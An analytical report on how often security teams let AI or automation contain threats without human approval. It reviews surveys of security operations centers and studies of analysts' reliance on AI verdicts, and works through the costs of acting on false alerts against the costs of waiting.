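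The 29% in the Exabeam survey comes from a question that, at least as reported, specifies neither an action nor a severity. Someone who would let AI purge phishing emails could still say they don't trust it to "act on its own" if they took the phrase to cover every possible action.

Cyware's 77% and Torq's 3% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Oversight can mean approving an action in advance, reviewing a log afterwards, or being able to undo the action. A team that lets software isolate laptops and checks each case the next morning has human oversight without an approval step. Cyware also polled only about 100 people at a conference, so the 77% has a standard error of roughly 4 points and doesn't come from a random sample.

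Securonix's *Human-Governed AI Emerges as the Preferred Model for UK Security Operations* (2026), published in November, also reports survey data on preferences. It describes UK organizations as among the strongest advocates of human-approved AI. "Human-approved" is closer to an approval step than "human oversight" is, but favoring such a model doesn't establish how an organization has set up its own software.

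### AI in use, with its authority unstated

Other surveys count organizations that use AI agents or describe their SOC as autonomous. *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, Mitra's post for the software company Splunk, cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 65% of organizations already use agentic AI in their security work and 84% describe their work as AI-assisted or AI-augmented, not fully autonomous. Mitra doesn't give the sample size.

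The remaining 16% could include organizations that use no AI and respondents who didn't know, so it shouldn't be read as the share of SOCs that are fully autonomous. An "AI-assisted" SOC may also allow some autonomous actions, such as letting AI remove phishing emails on its own while analysts do everything else.

The word "autonomous" can also describe work that involves no response action. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations. In an investigation, the AI gathers evidence and decides whether an alert is genuine, which it may do without help and without changing any account, computer or email. An AI that wrongly dismisses an alert can leave an intruder undisturbed, but letting it investigate alone does not give it permission to isolate anything. The survey also found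 that 39% have AI in full production across tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, which measures how widely they use it rather than what it may do.

The term "remediation" has a similar problem. SecurityInfoWatch also covered a survey for the security company Kai, in which 32% of respondents said their organizations already permit automated remediation. In June, Wakefield Research questioned 500 CISOs at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million for the survey. But the survey concerned vulnerability management, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses that attackers could use. Remediation in that field usually means a fix such as installing a software update before an attack. The 32% is therefore not evidence that organizations let AI contain intruders, and it isn't comparable to Darktrace's 14%.

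The largest of these surveys, Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026), covered 8,000 security practitioners. Its headline results cover how widely organizations have deployed AI agents and whether they have governance over them, but not what the agents may do without approval. Governance could mean requiring approval for every action or listing actions that need none. The report's example of an AI that recommends isolating a computer, with 71% confidence, and waits for human authorization is invented, so it isn't evidence of how SOCs work.

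An October 2026 survey by Flashpoint, which sells information about cyber threats, found that 25% of teams actively use agentic AI, 20% are running a closed pilot, 35% are looking at adopting it within the next 12 to 24 months, and 20% have no plans to adopt it, according to Palmer (2026) in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Among teams using or piloting agents, the agents' tasks include finding information and prioritizing alerts, as well as two response actions, blocking IP addresses and updating blocklists. Palmer adds that some organizations have let AI take automated action that directly affects security operations, while many remain wary of giving it that authority.

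Palmer's account doesn't include the share of respondents whose agents block addresses, or whether a person approves each block. That share can't exceed the 45% who use or pilot agents if respondents answered consistently, and it is probably much lower, since some will use agents only to look things up.

Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same 45%. Palmer writes that most teams are reluctant to deploy agentic AI, citing the finding that only a quarter actively use it. Sandle (2026), in *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?*, reports that almost half are using or piloting it. Both are accurate, but Sandle specifies that this is AI for threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, while Palmer refers to cybersecurity teams in general. Gibson (2026), in *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate*, also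 describes a report on enterprise threat intelligence programs. Staff in such programs may supply a list of dangerous addresses without having authority to isolate a computer or disable an account, so their use of agents is weak evidence of what a SOC allows.

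## Which actions run automatically and which wait for approval

A common view in the field is that organizations automate email and file actions first, and host isolation and account disabling last. Few surveys can test this, because few cover each action separately. Those that break automation down mostly do so by process (such as phishing response) or by stage (such as detection and containment). A single process can include several response actions or none.

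### Phishing response and other processes

According to SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), organizations most often automate phishing response (52%), followed by vulnerability management (43%) and data enrichment (42%). Neither of the last two stops an attack in progress. Data enrichment adds background to an alert, such as who owns the computer or whether an address has a bad reputation.

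Automated phishing response may not include any automatic response actions either. Suppose an employee of the freight company reports a suspicious email. Software can compare the message with known scams, open the attachment in a sealed test environment, and, if the message is harmless, thank the employee and close the report. If the message is malicious, the company still has to remove the other copies, block the sender, and reset the password of anyone who typed it into a fake login page. Automating only the sorting saves analysts most of the work, and a company that does this can truthfully say it has automated phishing response even if an analyst approves every removal.

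The 52% could also underestimate automatic email purging, because companies may not count a built-in function such as Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge as a process they have automated. The SANS survey also asked about the difficulties of SOAR, so respondents may have been thinking mainly of playbooks. The share of organizations that purge email without approval could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

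Phishing response also came first in Palo Alto Networks' *The State of Security Automation*, an older survey of 266 IT and security professionals that seems to date from about 2022. Thirty-seven percent of respondents had automated it, compared with 29% for vulnerability management and 28% for network security operations. One respondent said that automation had made phishing response more than ten times faster, but that an analyst still had to investigate emails with several layers of links.

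The Palo Alto Networks survey listed every process that SANS names in its summary, so these two surveys are easier to compare than most. The rise from 37% to 52% is too large to be due to chance, unless only about 50 people answered the SANS question. Everyone in the Palo Alto Networks survey worked at an organization with at least 1,000 employees, while the largest group in the SANS survey worked at smaller ones. But Lemon found that larger organizations tend to report more automation, so this difference would make a real rise look smaller.

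SANS describes breach response as more a future priority than a current capability. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, it was the process respondents most often planned to automate within 18 months (22%). This only weakly supports the idea that organizations automate containment late, because breach response can involve restoring data, calling in lawyers and notifying regulators as well as isolating computers and disabling accounts. A team whose software isolates laptops automatically could reasonably say that it hasn't automated breach response.

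SANS Institute reports that about 45% of organizations are aiming to automate at least half of their incident response, and another 35% at least three-quarters. What they would need to automate depends on how they measure that share. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 74% of respondents put phishing alerts among their three most common types of incident. A team that counts incidents might get close to half by automating phishing alone, without letting software act on any account or server.

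Figures based on detections also don't show which actions run automatically. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) covers a report by the network security company ExtraHop, which found that 68% of threat detections need a person to resolve them. The other 32% might be mostly purged emails, quarantined files and false positives that software closed, and might not include any isolated computers.

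### AI in detection and in containment

Tines, which sells workflow automation, surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners for its Security Hype Check. The results appeared in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026). Sixty-four percent of respondents use AI to detect threats or anomalies, but 26% use it for containment, "such as isolating a host or disabling an account".

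The 26% who use AI for containment are about 18 people. The standard error is 5.2 percentage points, so the range within two standard errors is about 15% to 36%. The 38-point gap between detection and containment is more certain than either figure. Its standard error would be largest if nobody used AI for both, which Tines doesn't report, and even then it would be 10.4 points, less than a third of the gap. So among people like these respondents, AI is clearly more common in detection than in containment. Tines notes that the results are self-reported and don't describe the industry as a whole.

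As in the Torq survey, respondents who use AI for containment may still require approval before it acts. Another answer in the Tines survey gives limited evidence of how many do. In that answer, 9% of respondents, or about six people, described their AI as heavily integrated, with autonomy to act on some decisions. If they were the only ones whose AI acts alone, then at least 12 of the 18 who use it for containment keep a person in charge of the decision. Six may be an undercount, because the answer combines autonomy with heavy integration. A team with one lightly used AI tool that isolates laptops by itself might have chosen a different answer. On the other hand, the six may let their AI act alone only on minor tasks, such as closing duplicate alerts.

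Tines's wording also combines two quite different actions in one answer. The freight company's software automatically isolates laptops but doesn't automatically disable accounts, and this answer can't distinguish that company from one that automates both.

Other surveys also report higher figures for detection than for response. Lemon found that 53% of organizations use machine learning for threat detection and 36% use it to get from detection to response. Darktrace asked a looser question, about where AI is having the greatest impact. *Cybersecurity Tools*, a chapter of its 2026 report, gives 72% for threat detection and anomaly spotting and 48% for automated response and containment. Respondents could choose automated response without using it themselves, because of what a product promises or because it once stopped an attack at another company. Darktrace's own customers may also be overrepresented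 among respondents.

BlinkOps' *2025 State of AI-Driven Security Automation* (2025), also from an automation vendor, reports that 53% of organizations plan to introduce AI agents to detect and classify threats, and 43% plan to use them for "automated isolation of users or devices". This wording describes an autonomous action more clearly than Tines's does, but it still doesn't separate user accounts from devices. Many of these organizations may keep an approval step for their more important machines, since 52% expect human oversight in high-risk scenarios. Only 27% are ready to let AI operate autonomously in core parts of their security systems.

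Two surveys show no clear gap between the use of AI for triage or detection and its use for response. In Torq's survey of CISOs and SOC leaders, 35% use AI for triage and 37% for containment. The 2-point difference could easily be chance, but with more than 450 respondents, triage could be at most about 6 points ahead, allowing for two standard errors. In SANS's 2026 AI survey, automated incident response and anomaly detection tied at 39%.

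| Survey | Detection or triage | Response or containment | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tines, in Cybersecurity Dive | 64% | 26% | Use of AI |
| Darktrace | 72% | 48% | Where AI has the most impact |
| Lemon | 53% | 36% | Use of machine learning |
| BlinkOps | 53% | 43% | Plans for AI agents |
| SANS 2026 AI survey | 39% | 39% | Use of AI |
| Torq | 35% | 37% | Use of AI |

The surveys probably disagree in part because they compare containment with different tasks. Detection products have included machine learning for years, so a team may be using it without ever having decided to adopt AI. Analysts used to do triage, and a team that hands it to AI has usually chosen to do so. This would explain the low figure for triage in the Torq survey, but not the tie in the SANS survey.

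In the Torq survey, 94% of respondents use AI in the SOC, and the average SOC has seven AI tools, yet only about a third use AI for triage, the job that AI vendors advertise most. Perhaps the triage figure is low because respondents counted only the stages where AI does most of the work. Their confidence in AI follows the expected order, at 97% for triage, 95% for remediation and 92% for containment, but the differences are too small to explain much about what they automate.

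The share using AI in containment was 37% in the Torq survey and 26% in the Tines survey. The Tines survey had only 70 respondents, so the difference is slightly under two standard errors and could be due to chance. Between a quarter and two-fifths of security teams seem to use AI in containment in some way. These figures don't measure how many teams let it contain anything without approval. The closest figure is Darktrace's 14%, which doesn't specify the actions.

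### The same task with and without a person

In one survey, respondents could choose separate answers for AI that does a task with a person and AI that does it alone. Opinion Matters conducted the survey for ThreatQuotient, a threat intelligence company owned by Securonix. The respondents were 750 senior security professionals in the UK, the US and Australia. They worked in five sectors, including finance, retail and defense, all at organizations with more than 2,000 employees.

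According to Securonix's *Cybersecurity Teams Harness Automation and AI To Drive Productivity Gains* (2025), the top use of AI is "assisting triage and analysis of actions with a human in the loop", at 36%. Triage and analysis "through automation" comes second. The announcement gives no percentage for it but gives 35% for vulnerability assessments, so if the ranking is correct, the share for automated triage must be between 35% and 36%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the two ways of doing triage are practically tied.

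A tie is a little surprising if organizations generally insist on a human in the loop, though triage is a weak test of this because an AI that sorts alerts badly doesn't disconnect anyone. The phrase "analysis of actions" is somewhat ambiguous, but it sounds more like evaluating possible actions than taking them. Some of these uses may also only be planned, since Securonix describes the 35% as those who "use or plan to use" AI for vulnerability assessments.

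None of the most common uses is a response action. If the survey offered containment as an answer, at most about 36% of respondents chose it, which is consistent with the Tines and Torq figures.

The preference for human involvement may vary by country. GlobeNewswire's *Cyber Security Teams Harness Automation and AI to Drive Productivity Gains* (2025), the UK version of the announcement, reports that the top three uses there all involve AI working with people: vulnerability assessment and prioritization (39%), triage with a human in the loop (38%), and analytics and threat detection (37%). If a third of the sample was British, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so neither their order nor the difference between the UK's 38% for triage and the overall 36% means much.

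Ward, an executive at Securonix, writes in *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Automation and AI Adoption* that US organizations have been faster to adopt autonomous triage, that British ones prefer human oversight, and that the financial sector is notably comfortable with autonomous triage. He doesn't give percentages. The differences concern only triage, so they don't show that American companies or banks are quicker to let software disable an account.

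The previous year's edition covered automation more broadly. ThreatQuotient's *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Automation Adoption* (2024) names incident response, threat hunting and phishing analysis as persistently popular uses. "Phishing analysis" is narrower than SANS's "phishing response" and fits sorting reports better than removing messages. "Incident response" could include any action from quarantining a file to isolating a server.

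### The figures for each action

The 2019 SANS incident response survey came closest to asking about actions one by one. Bromiley reported that 35% of respondents blocked addresses manually, 52% removed files manually, and 58% manually updated policies and rules after an investigation. With only about 90 respondents, the 17-point gap between blocking addresses and removing files is about 2.3 standard errors if the two answers were unrelated. They probably were related, because a team that does one job by hand is more likely to do the other by hand. That would make the standard error smaller and the gap more convincing.

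This survey can't show the order in which organizations automate actions, because its list of tasks covers computers, files and network addresses but not email or accounts. It therefore omits the action that is said to come first and one of the two said to come last. SANS repeated the survey four years later, but the main findings on automation in *2023 Survey* (Roddie and Williams, 2023) concern obstacles to adoption rather than individual tasks.

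*Results Are in* (Gruber and Marsh, 2026) reports on an Omdia survey of 385 people about AI agents in security operations, including what organizations use them for, but the public summary doesn't break the uses down by response action. *Human Oversight of Automated Remediation* (Marks, Marsh and Lundell, 2026), also from Omdia, addresses approval directly. Its summary contains no percentages, and it describes remediation partly as resolving vulnerabilities, so the results may have the same limitation as the Kai survey's.

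The table below gives the closest survey figure for each response action described at the start of this report. A dash means that none of these surveys has a figure for that action.

| Action | Closest figure | Source | Year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email purge | 52% have automated phishing response | SANS Institute | 2024 | Automation of a wider process |
| File quarantine | 52% remove rogue files manually | Bromiley | 2019 | Lack of automation, for a similar action |
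| Stopping a process | 6% to 23% automated only (range for all 14 tasks) | Bromiley | 2019 | Automation |
| Address blocking | 35% do it manually | Bromiley | 2019 | Lack of automation |
| Ending a session | — | — | — | — |
| Forced password reset | — | — | — | — |
| Account disabling | 26% use AI for containment, such as this or host isolation | Tines, in Cybersecurity Dive | 2026 | Use of AI |
| Host isolation | 26% use AI for containment, such as this or account disabling | Tines, in Cybersecurity Dive | 2026 | Use of AI |

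No row measures whether actions run without approval. The figures also can't be ranked against each other. The 52% for phishing response covers any kind of automation, while the 26% for containment covers only AI. An organization whose EDR software isolates computers under fixed rules might not count toward the 26%. The 2019 range of 6% to 23% provides a second figure for host isolation, since isolating infected machines was one of the 14 tasks.

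### How well the surveys support the usual order

The best evidence is for email, but it is indirect. Phishing response came first in both the SANS and the Palo Alto Networks surveys, ahead of vulnerability management by 9 and 8 points, so it is very likely the security process that organizations automate most often among those the surveys listed. Purging email is an obvious part of phishing response to automate, but neither survey shows how many teams have automated purging or how many have kept an approval step for it.

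File quarantine may well be among the most automated actions, but the surveys offer almost no support for this. Bromiley's figures, which rank file removal behind address blocking, may be misleading because the question was about remediating incidents. Antivirus software often quarantines a file before anyone has opened an incident, so respondents would have little reason to count that as remediation. The files a team removes by hand are probably the ones its antivirus software missed.

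Based on evidence from 2019, address blocking belongs near the front of the order because it was less often manual than the other two tasks Bromiley singled out. That evidence is seven years old and covers only addresses that attackers use to control malware, which few employees would miss if they were blocked.

The claim that organizations automate actions on hosts and accounts last depends mostly on the Tines survey, which compares containment with detection. Supporting the claim would require comparing containment with milder response actions, such as email purging, which the survey doesn't do. Breach response ranks low in the SANS and Palo Alto Networks surveys, which gives the claim some support, but breach response involves much more than containment. The order is plausible because mistakenly isolating a server does much more damage than mistakenly purging an email, but the surveys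 barely test it.

Tines and BlinkOps both combine actions on hosts and accounts in a single answer, so their results provide little evidence of whether organizations automate host actions first. The Palo Alto Networks list includes user onboarding and offboarding, which normally involves disabling the accounts of people who leave. But an organization can automate offboarding without letting security software disable the account of someone who still works there.

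A survey could test the whole order without an especially large sample if it asked the same people about every action. For example, if 300 people answered, 50% might purge email without approval and 40% might isolate computers without approval. If everyone in the second group were also in the first, the standard error of the 10-point gap would be only 1.7 points. The overlap would probably be less complete in practice, which would increase the standard error. The survey would also have to ask whether a person approves each action before it happens, instead of whether the organization has "automated" it.

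## Why respondents keep a human approval step

Surveys rarely ask security teams directly why they want a person to approve response actions. Instead, they ask what limits AI's autonomy, what hinders the use of AI, or why an organization hasn't automated. The table below gives the main answers from three surveys. Respondents to the Kohgadai and SANS surveys could choose more than one answer.

| Reason | Share | Source | What the figure measures |
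|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 74% | Darktrace | Limiting AI's autonomy in the SOC until this improves |
| Data privacy and the training of AI models | 44% | Kohgadai | Barrier to AI |
| Explainability | 41% | Kohgadai | Barrier to AI |
| Cost | 36% | Kohgadai | Barrier to AI |
| Integration with existing tools | 35% | Kohgadai | Barrier to AI |
| Accuracy compared with human investigation | 32% | Kohgadai | Barrier to AI |
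| Lack of budget | 42% | SANS Institute | Reason for not automating |
| Lack of skills | 41% | SANS Institute | Reason for not automating |
| Lack of management support | 29% | SANS Institute | Reason for not automating |

Only Darktrace's question mentions autonomy. Kohgadai's barriers seem to concern whether to adopt AI at all, since he calls the top two "procurement questions". The reasons in the 2024 SANS survey cover automation of every kind. A respondent could cite any of those barriers or reasons without having a view on approval steps.

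### Explainability

In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents are limiting AI's autonomy until it becomes more explainable, meaning that people can better see how it reached its output. Similarly, 92% won't trust a defensive AI tool unless they understand how it reaches its decisions. Yet 89% say they already have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, and 88% are confident they can explain those outputs to business decision-makers and regulators.

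If 89% of respondents say they have good visibility and 74% say they are waiting for better explanations, at least 63% must have said both (89 + 74 − 100).

The two answers can be consistent, because visibility that is good enough for checking an AI's recommendations may not be good enough for letting it act autonomously. An AI might recommend disabling an account because of a sign-in from a new country, an unfamiliar device and a large download. The analyst can follow the reasoning and still not know that the employee is on a business trip with a borrowed laptop. An approval step also lets the analyst read the explanation before anything happens, whereas an explanation of an autonomous action may come after the damage.

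Some of the tension probably comes from the survey questions. Few security managers would want to admit that they can't explain their tools to a regulator, which would push up the 88% and 89%. "Until explainability improves" is also a respectable reason to give for caution that may have other causes. When Prophet Security's survey included explainability in a list of barriers, 41% chose it. That question was different, but 41% may be closer to the share for whom explainability is a main concern.

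Concerns about explainability can't account for all the caution. In the Darktrace survey, 85% of respondents require approval, let AI only recommend, or give it no role in decisions. Even if all of the 74% belong to this group, another 11% of respondents must have other reasons.

### Wrong verdicts and false positives

Accuracy is the least-cited barrier in Kohgadai's table, at 32%, but his other figures suggest more people should worry about it. Among AI users, 30% say the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. Another 44% put agreement at 70% to 89%, and 22% at 50% to 69%. About two-thirds of teams therefore see the AI disagree with an experienced analyst in more than one case in ten. Kohgadai also reports that 57% require a person to review every verdict before an alert is closed. These figures cover verdicts of all kinds, and most alerts are harmless, so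 they don't show how often the AI is wrong when it proposes to isolate a computer.

In SANS's 2026 AI survey, 63% of practitioners saw serious weaknesses in how AI detects threats or responds to them, a much larger share than a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). Their main complaints were false positives, trouble spotting new threats, and confident output that turns out to be wrong. One respondent, quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks*, said the team treats its AI as "a digital intern" and checks its work.

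False positives were a problem before SOCs began using language models. *SANS Detection & Response Survey*, a summary of Lemon's 2025 survey by the security company OPSWAT, gives a figure of 73% for false positives but doesn't include the survey question. The figure is probably the share of respondents who named false positives as a difficulty in detecting threats, and shouldn't be read as the share of alerts that are false. False positives do more harm when software responds to them automatically, because a false alert in an analyst's queue wastes some of the analyst's time, while one that triggers isolation takes someone's computer off the network.

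### Privacy, budget and skills

Data privacy, the top concern on Kohgadai's list, is a poor reason for an approval step, because the concern is about what the AI reads and whether a vendor trains models on it, and the AI has already read the data by the time it proposes an action. Regulated data is an exception. Kohgadai advises keeping a person in charge of actions that touch health records, HR files and similar records, because acting without a documented human decision can create a compliance risk.

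Lack of budget, skills and management support mostly reflects limited capacity rather than distrust of automation. SANS Institute also reports that 68% of respondents find the engineering effort of deploying and maintaining automation the most challenging attribute of SOAR, followed by software costs (48%) and immature or poorly defined processes (40%). These problems explain why a team still does a job by hand, but not why it keeps an approval step in a playbook that already works, since removing the step takes little money or engineering. A shortage of engineers may still contribute indirectly, because a team with nobody to write exceptions for its servers, or to test what happens when a detection misfires, may keep the approval step as an easier substitute.

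Tines' *Voice of Security* (2026), a larger survey with more than 1,800 respondents, has a similar mix of reasons. It ranks security and compliance concerns as the top barrier to getting value from AI and automation, ahead of budget constraints, integration gaps and legacy systems. More money would help with most of these barriers, but it wouldn't make a manager who distrusts the software's verdicts more willing to let it act without approval.

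### Weighing a wrong action against a late one

Behind most of the trust reasons is a choice between two kinds of loss. Acting at once does harm if the alert is false, and waiting for approval does harm if it is real. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is right, *L* the loss that waiting would cause if it is, and *D* the cost of a wrong action. Waiting costs *p* × *L* on average, and acting at once costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. Acting without waiting is therefore cheaper when:

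*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Adding *p* × *D* to both sides gives *p* × (*D* + *L*) > *D*, so the software should act when:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

*L* covers only the extra damage done during the wait. It excludes damage done before the alert fired, because acting at once wouldn't prevent it.

The table applies the rule to three actions. All the dollar figures are invented.

| Action | *D*, cost of a wrong action | *L*, loss from waiting | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
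|---|---|---|---|
| Purge an email | $5 | $500 | 1% |
| Isolate a laptop | $500 | $20,000 | 2.4% |
| Disable a payment service account | $200,000 | $100,000 | 67% |

With these figures, the company could purge 99 harmless emails for each malicious one and still come out slightly ahead, since the 99 mistakes would cost $495 and one timely purge would save $500. Disabling the payment account is justified only if the alert is at least about twice as likely to be right as wrong.

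Real values of *p* vary widely. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts judged 11 of them malicious, or about 12%. That is far above the 1% threshold, so a company with the invented costs above should purge every reported email without reviewing it. Few companies would want to, probably because $500 is too high an estimate of *L*. The employee who reported the email isn't going to click on it, and perhaps hardly anyone else will in the next half hour. If waiting costs only $20, the threshold rises to 20% and the company should review the email first.

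For an ordinary alert, *p* can be much lower. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that analysts at large organizations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that a negligible fraction of these are confirmed compromises. If one in 1,000 were, a company that isolated a laptop on every alert would spend about $500,000 on mistakes for every $20,000 it saved. Automatic isolation makes sense only for detections that are right far more often.

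A *p* above the 2.4% threshold for a laptop doesn't always justify cutting it off either. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8% of SOC alerts about the use of AI between February and June 2026 concerned genuine security risks. But if the risk is that an employee uses an unapproved chatbot, waiting an hour does very little harm, so the threshold for cutting off the laptop is much higher than 2.4%.

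Kohgadai recommends a similar rule without the arithmetic, based on the harm a wrong action would do and the confidence in the detection. He would automate low-harm actions when confidence is high, and keep high-harm actions manual unless confidence is very high. He departs from the cost rule in two cases. If an alert is usually false, he advises fixing the detection before automating any response to it, even a harmless one, because failures discourage teams from automating anything else. He would also never automate actions on the payments path, however good the evidence. The cost rule would disable the payment account at 95% confidence, but his caution makes more sense if nobody really knows *D*.

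### Unknown dependencies, blame and repeated mistakes

Using the rule requires a figure for *D*, which a company often can't supply because it doesn't know what depends on the machine or account. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI investigators, Antipov (2026) warns that without a record of what each machine does and what would happen if it stopped, an automatic defense could interrupt sales or cut the company off from its backups.

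Even a small chance that wrongly isolating a computer will be very expensive raises the threshold. Suppose that wrongly isolating a computer listed as a laptop costs $500 in 99 cases out of 100, but $200,000 in the other case because the computer runs something important. The average *D* is then $2,495 (0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $200,000), and the threshold rises from 2.4% to 11%. With an accurate list of machines, the company could exclude the important one and keep the 2.4% threshold for the others.

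The rule also counts losses to the whole company, while the person who chooses the setting may weigh them differently. Everyone knows which team enabled the software if it wrongly shuts down the payroll server, but people may mainly blame the intruder if an attack spreads while an alert waits for approval. The manager therefore has reason to demand more certainty than the company's interests require. Zeltser recommends naming one accountable person for each workflow in which AI could make costly mistakes, including those where a person still approves every action. This clarifies responsibility but could also make the named person more cautious. Regulators can create pressure to act faster, as the ICO did when it fined Capita after an infected device stayed connected for 58 hours.

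Finally, the rule treats each action as independent, although one faulty detection can trigger the same mistake on many machines. If a bad update makes ordinary accounting software look malicious, the freight company's security software might isolate all 800 laptops within minutes. At $500 each, the mistakes would cost $400,000, and the actual total would be higher because employees couldn't cover for one another. A company can reduce this risk without requiring approval for every action. For example, it could let the software isolate up to five laptops an hour and require approval for any more. Kohgadai also wants every program to have a kill switch that instantly disables an automatic action.

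### No agreement on acceptable disruption

In a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, Tines describes a case in which the missing information is about the business rather than the attack. A SOC detects suspicious activity in a service account that supports payment processing, and an AI agent recommends disabling the account. The account may be compromised, but disabling it could interrupt payments.

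Even with a better detector, the agent's estimate of *p* wouldn't be enough to decide whether to disable the account. Tines notes that a risk score doesn't show whether doing so would pause a background task or stop customers from completing purchases. In the invented example, stopping purchases costs $200,000 and sets the threshold at 67%. If disabling the account only paused a background task, at a cost of $1,000, the threshold would be 1%. At 50% confidence, disabling the account is therefore right in the second case and wrong in the first. The payments team may know which case applies even if the SOC doesn't.

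Even when both teams know the facts, somebody has to decide how much disruption the company will accept. According to Tines, many organizations haven't decided this, and a cautious SOC in that position has good reason to keep a person involved. Tines recommends that security staff and the owners of each service agree in advance on when the software may contain a threat immediately and when it needs approval. The agreement should also cover what happens when evidence is incomplete or an approver can't be reached. Tines warns against treating a lack of response as permission.

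This is a plausible explanation for why more teams use AI in detection than in containment, but the Tines survey doesn't test it. The article lists audit explainability, resourcing and compliance among the barriers its 70 respondents face, but gives no percentages for them. It also reports that 91% plan to give AI more autonomy in 2027. If missing agreements are the main obstacle, many of those plans will stall until the SOC has talked to the people who run payments.

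### How much waiting costs

The case against approval steps is that attackers can spread before anyone approves a response. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR software, measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal attacks in 2025, the average was 29 minutes. Attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes another intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

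Human review often takes longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes. In Kohgadai's survey, alerts wait a median of 23 minutes (average 55) before an analyst picks them up, and the investigation then takes a median of about 45 minutes (average 75). Even if an alert fired at the moment of entry, a typical team would first look at it about six minutes before the average breakout.

The averages somewhat overstate the case for automation. At Capita, the intruder was using an administrator account nearly four and a half hours after the break-in, so a response within two hours might have been quick enough. Automation can also be too slow. Software at QNET took 128 seconds to isolate a computer, which would be too long to stop a 27-second breakout.

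Approving an action also takes less time than investigating an alert from scratch. Kohgadai says a senior analyst can read one of his company's AI investigations in two minutes. He is promoting a product, but if his figure is roughly right, most of the delay comes from the alert sitting in a queue. A company can shorten that wait by paging someone and still keep the approval step.

The threshold depends heavily on how quickly an analyst can respond. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 if it spreads beyond one laptop, and has a 20% chance of spreading before an analyst responds. *L* is then $20,000, as in the table. If paging an analyst cuts the chance to 4%, *L* falls to $4,000 and the threshold for isolating the laptop rises from 2.4% to 11%. If nobody is on duty until morning and the chance is 80%, *L* is $80,000 and the threshold is 0.6%. These figures are also invented, but they show why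 a company might reasonably require approval during the day and let software act alone at night.

If nobody answers an approval request, the effect is the same as a refusal, and some alerts never get a response. Kohgadai reports that the average organization leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. According to Kelly, Dropzone AI's survey put the figure at 55% and found that only 2% of organizations fully investigate every alert. Antipov cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 specialists in which 63% of alerts went unaddressed. The companies behind all three figures sell products meant to help with unhandled alerts. An alert serious enough for software to propose isolation presumably gets attention more often than most, so these percentages probably overstate how often a proposed action would be ignored. Still, 60% of Kohgadai's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated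 later proved material, meaning that it put customer data, system uptime or the business at risk.

Letting AI dismiss false alerts would give analysts more time for other alerts, but it can also discard real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulation of a large company's systems. A language model dismissed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. It did better when fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The model then dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated worlds, though it dismissed four attacks in another three worlds. The simulated company logs everything and knows which identities belong together, so a real company would probably miss more attacks.

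### How well people catch the software's mistakes

An approval step is only useful if the approver notices mistakes, and some security teams doubt that approvers will. In a survey by Rapid7, a security vendor, 41% of respondents were worried about over-reliance on AI, such as teams deferring to it when an experienced analyst would have caught something it missed.

In October 2026, Antipov reported that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without one. This finding most likely comes from Bono's trial for Microsoft, which had a very similar result. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent, and a control group of 52 had no AI. A third group got the emails in the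 agent's order but didn't know the agent had ordered them. The agent had classified every email in the original sample correctly, so Bono changed some verdicts and wrote false explanations for them. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged.

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without AI. The difference is more than three standard errors. The analysts had been told that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so they had some reason to rely on them.

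This result is often relevant to closing alerts, but it provides little evidence about approving containment. When an AI proposes to purge an email or isolate a computer, it has judged something malicious, and Bono found no clear sign that analysts defer to that kind of judgment. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of analysts with AI called it malicious, compared with 48% of analysts without AI. The 6-point difference is smaller than its standard error of 9.6 points, but with groups of this size, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

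The 54% may be the more important number for approval steps. If those analysts had been approving purges, they would have stopped fewer than half of the mistaken ones and rejected 12% of the correct ones. The scoring partly explains this. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so by the same reasoning as in the cost rule, they could expect more points from answering "malicious" whenever the chance that an email was malicious exceeded 20%. Analysts deciding whether to disable a payment account would have reason to be much stricter.

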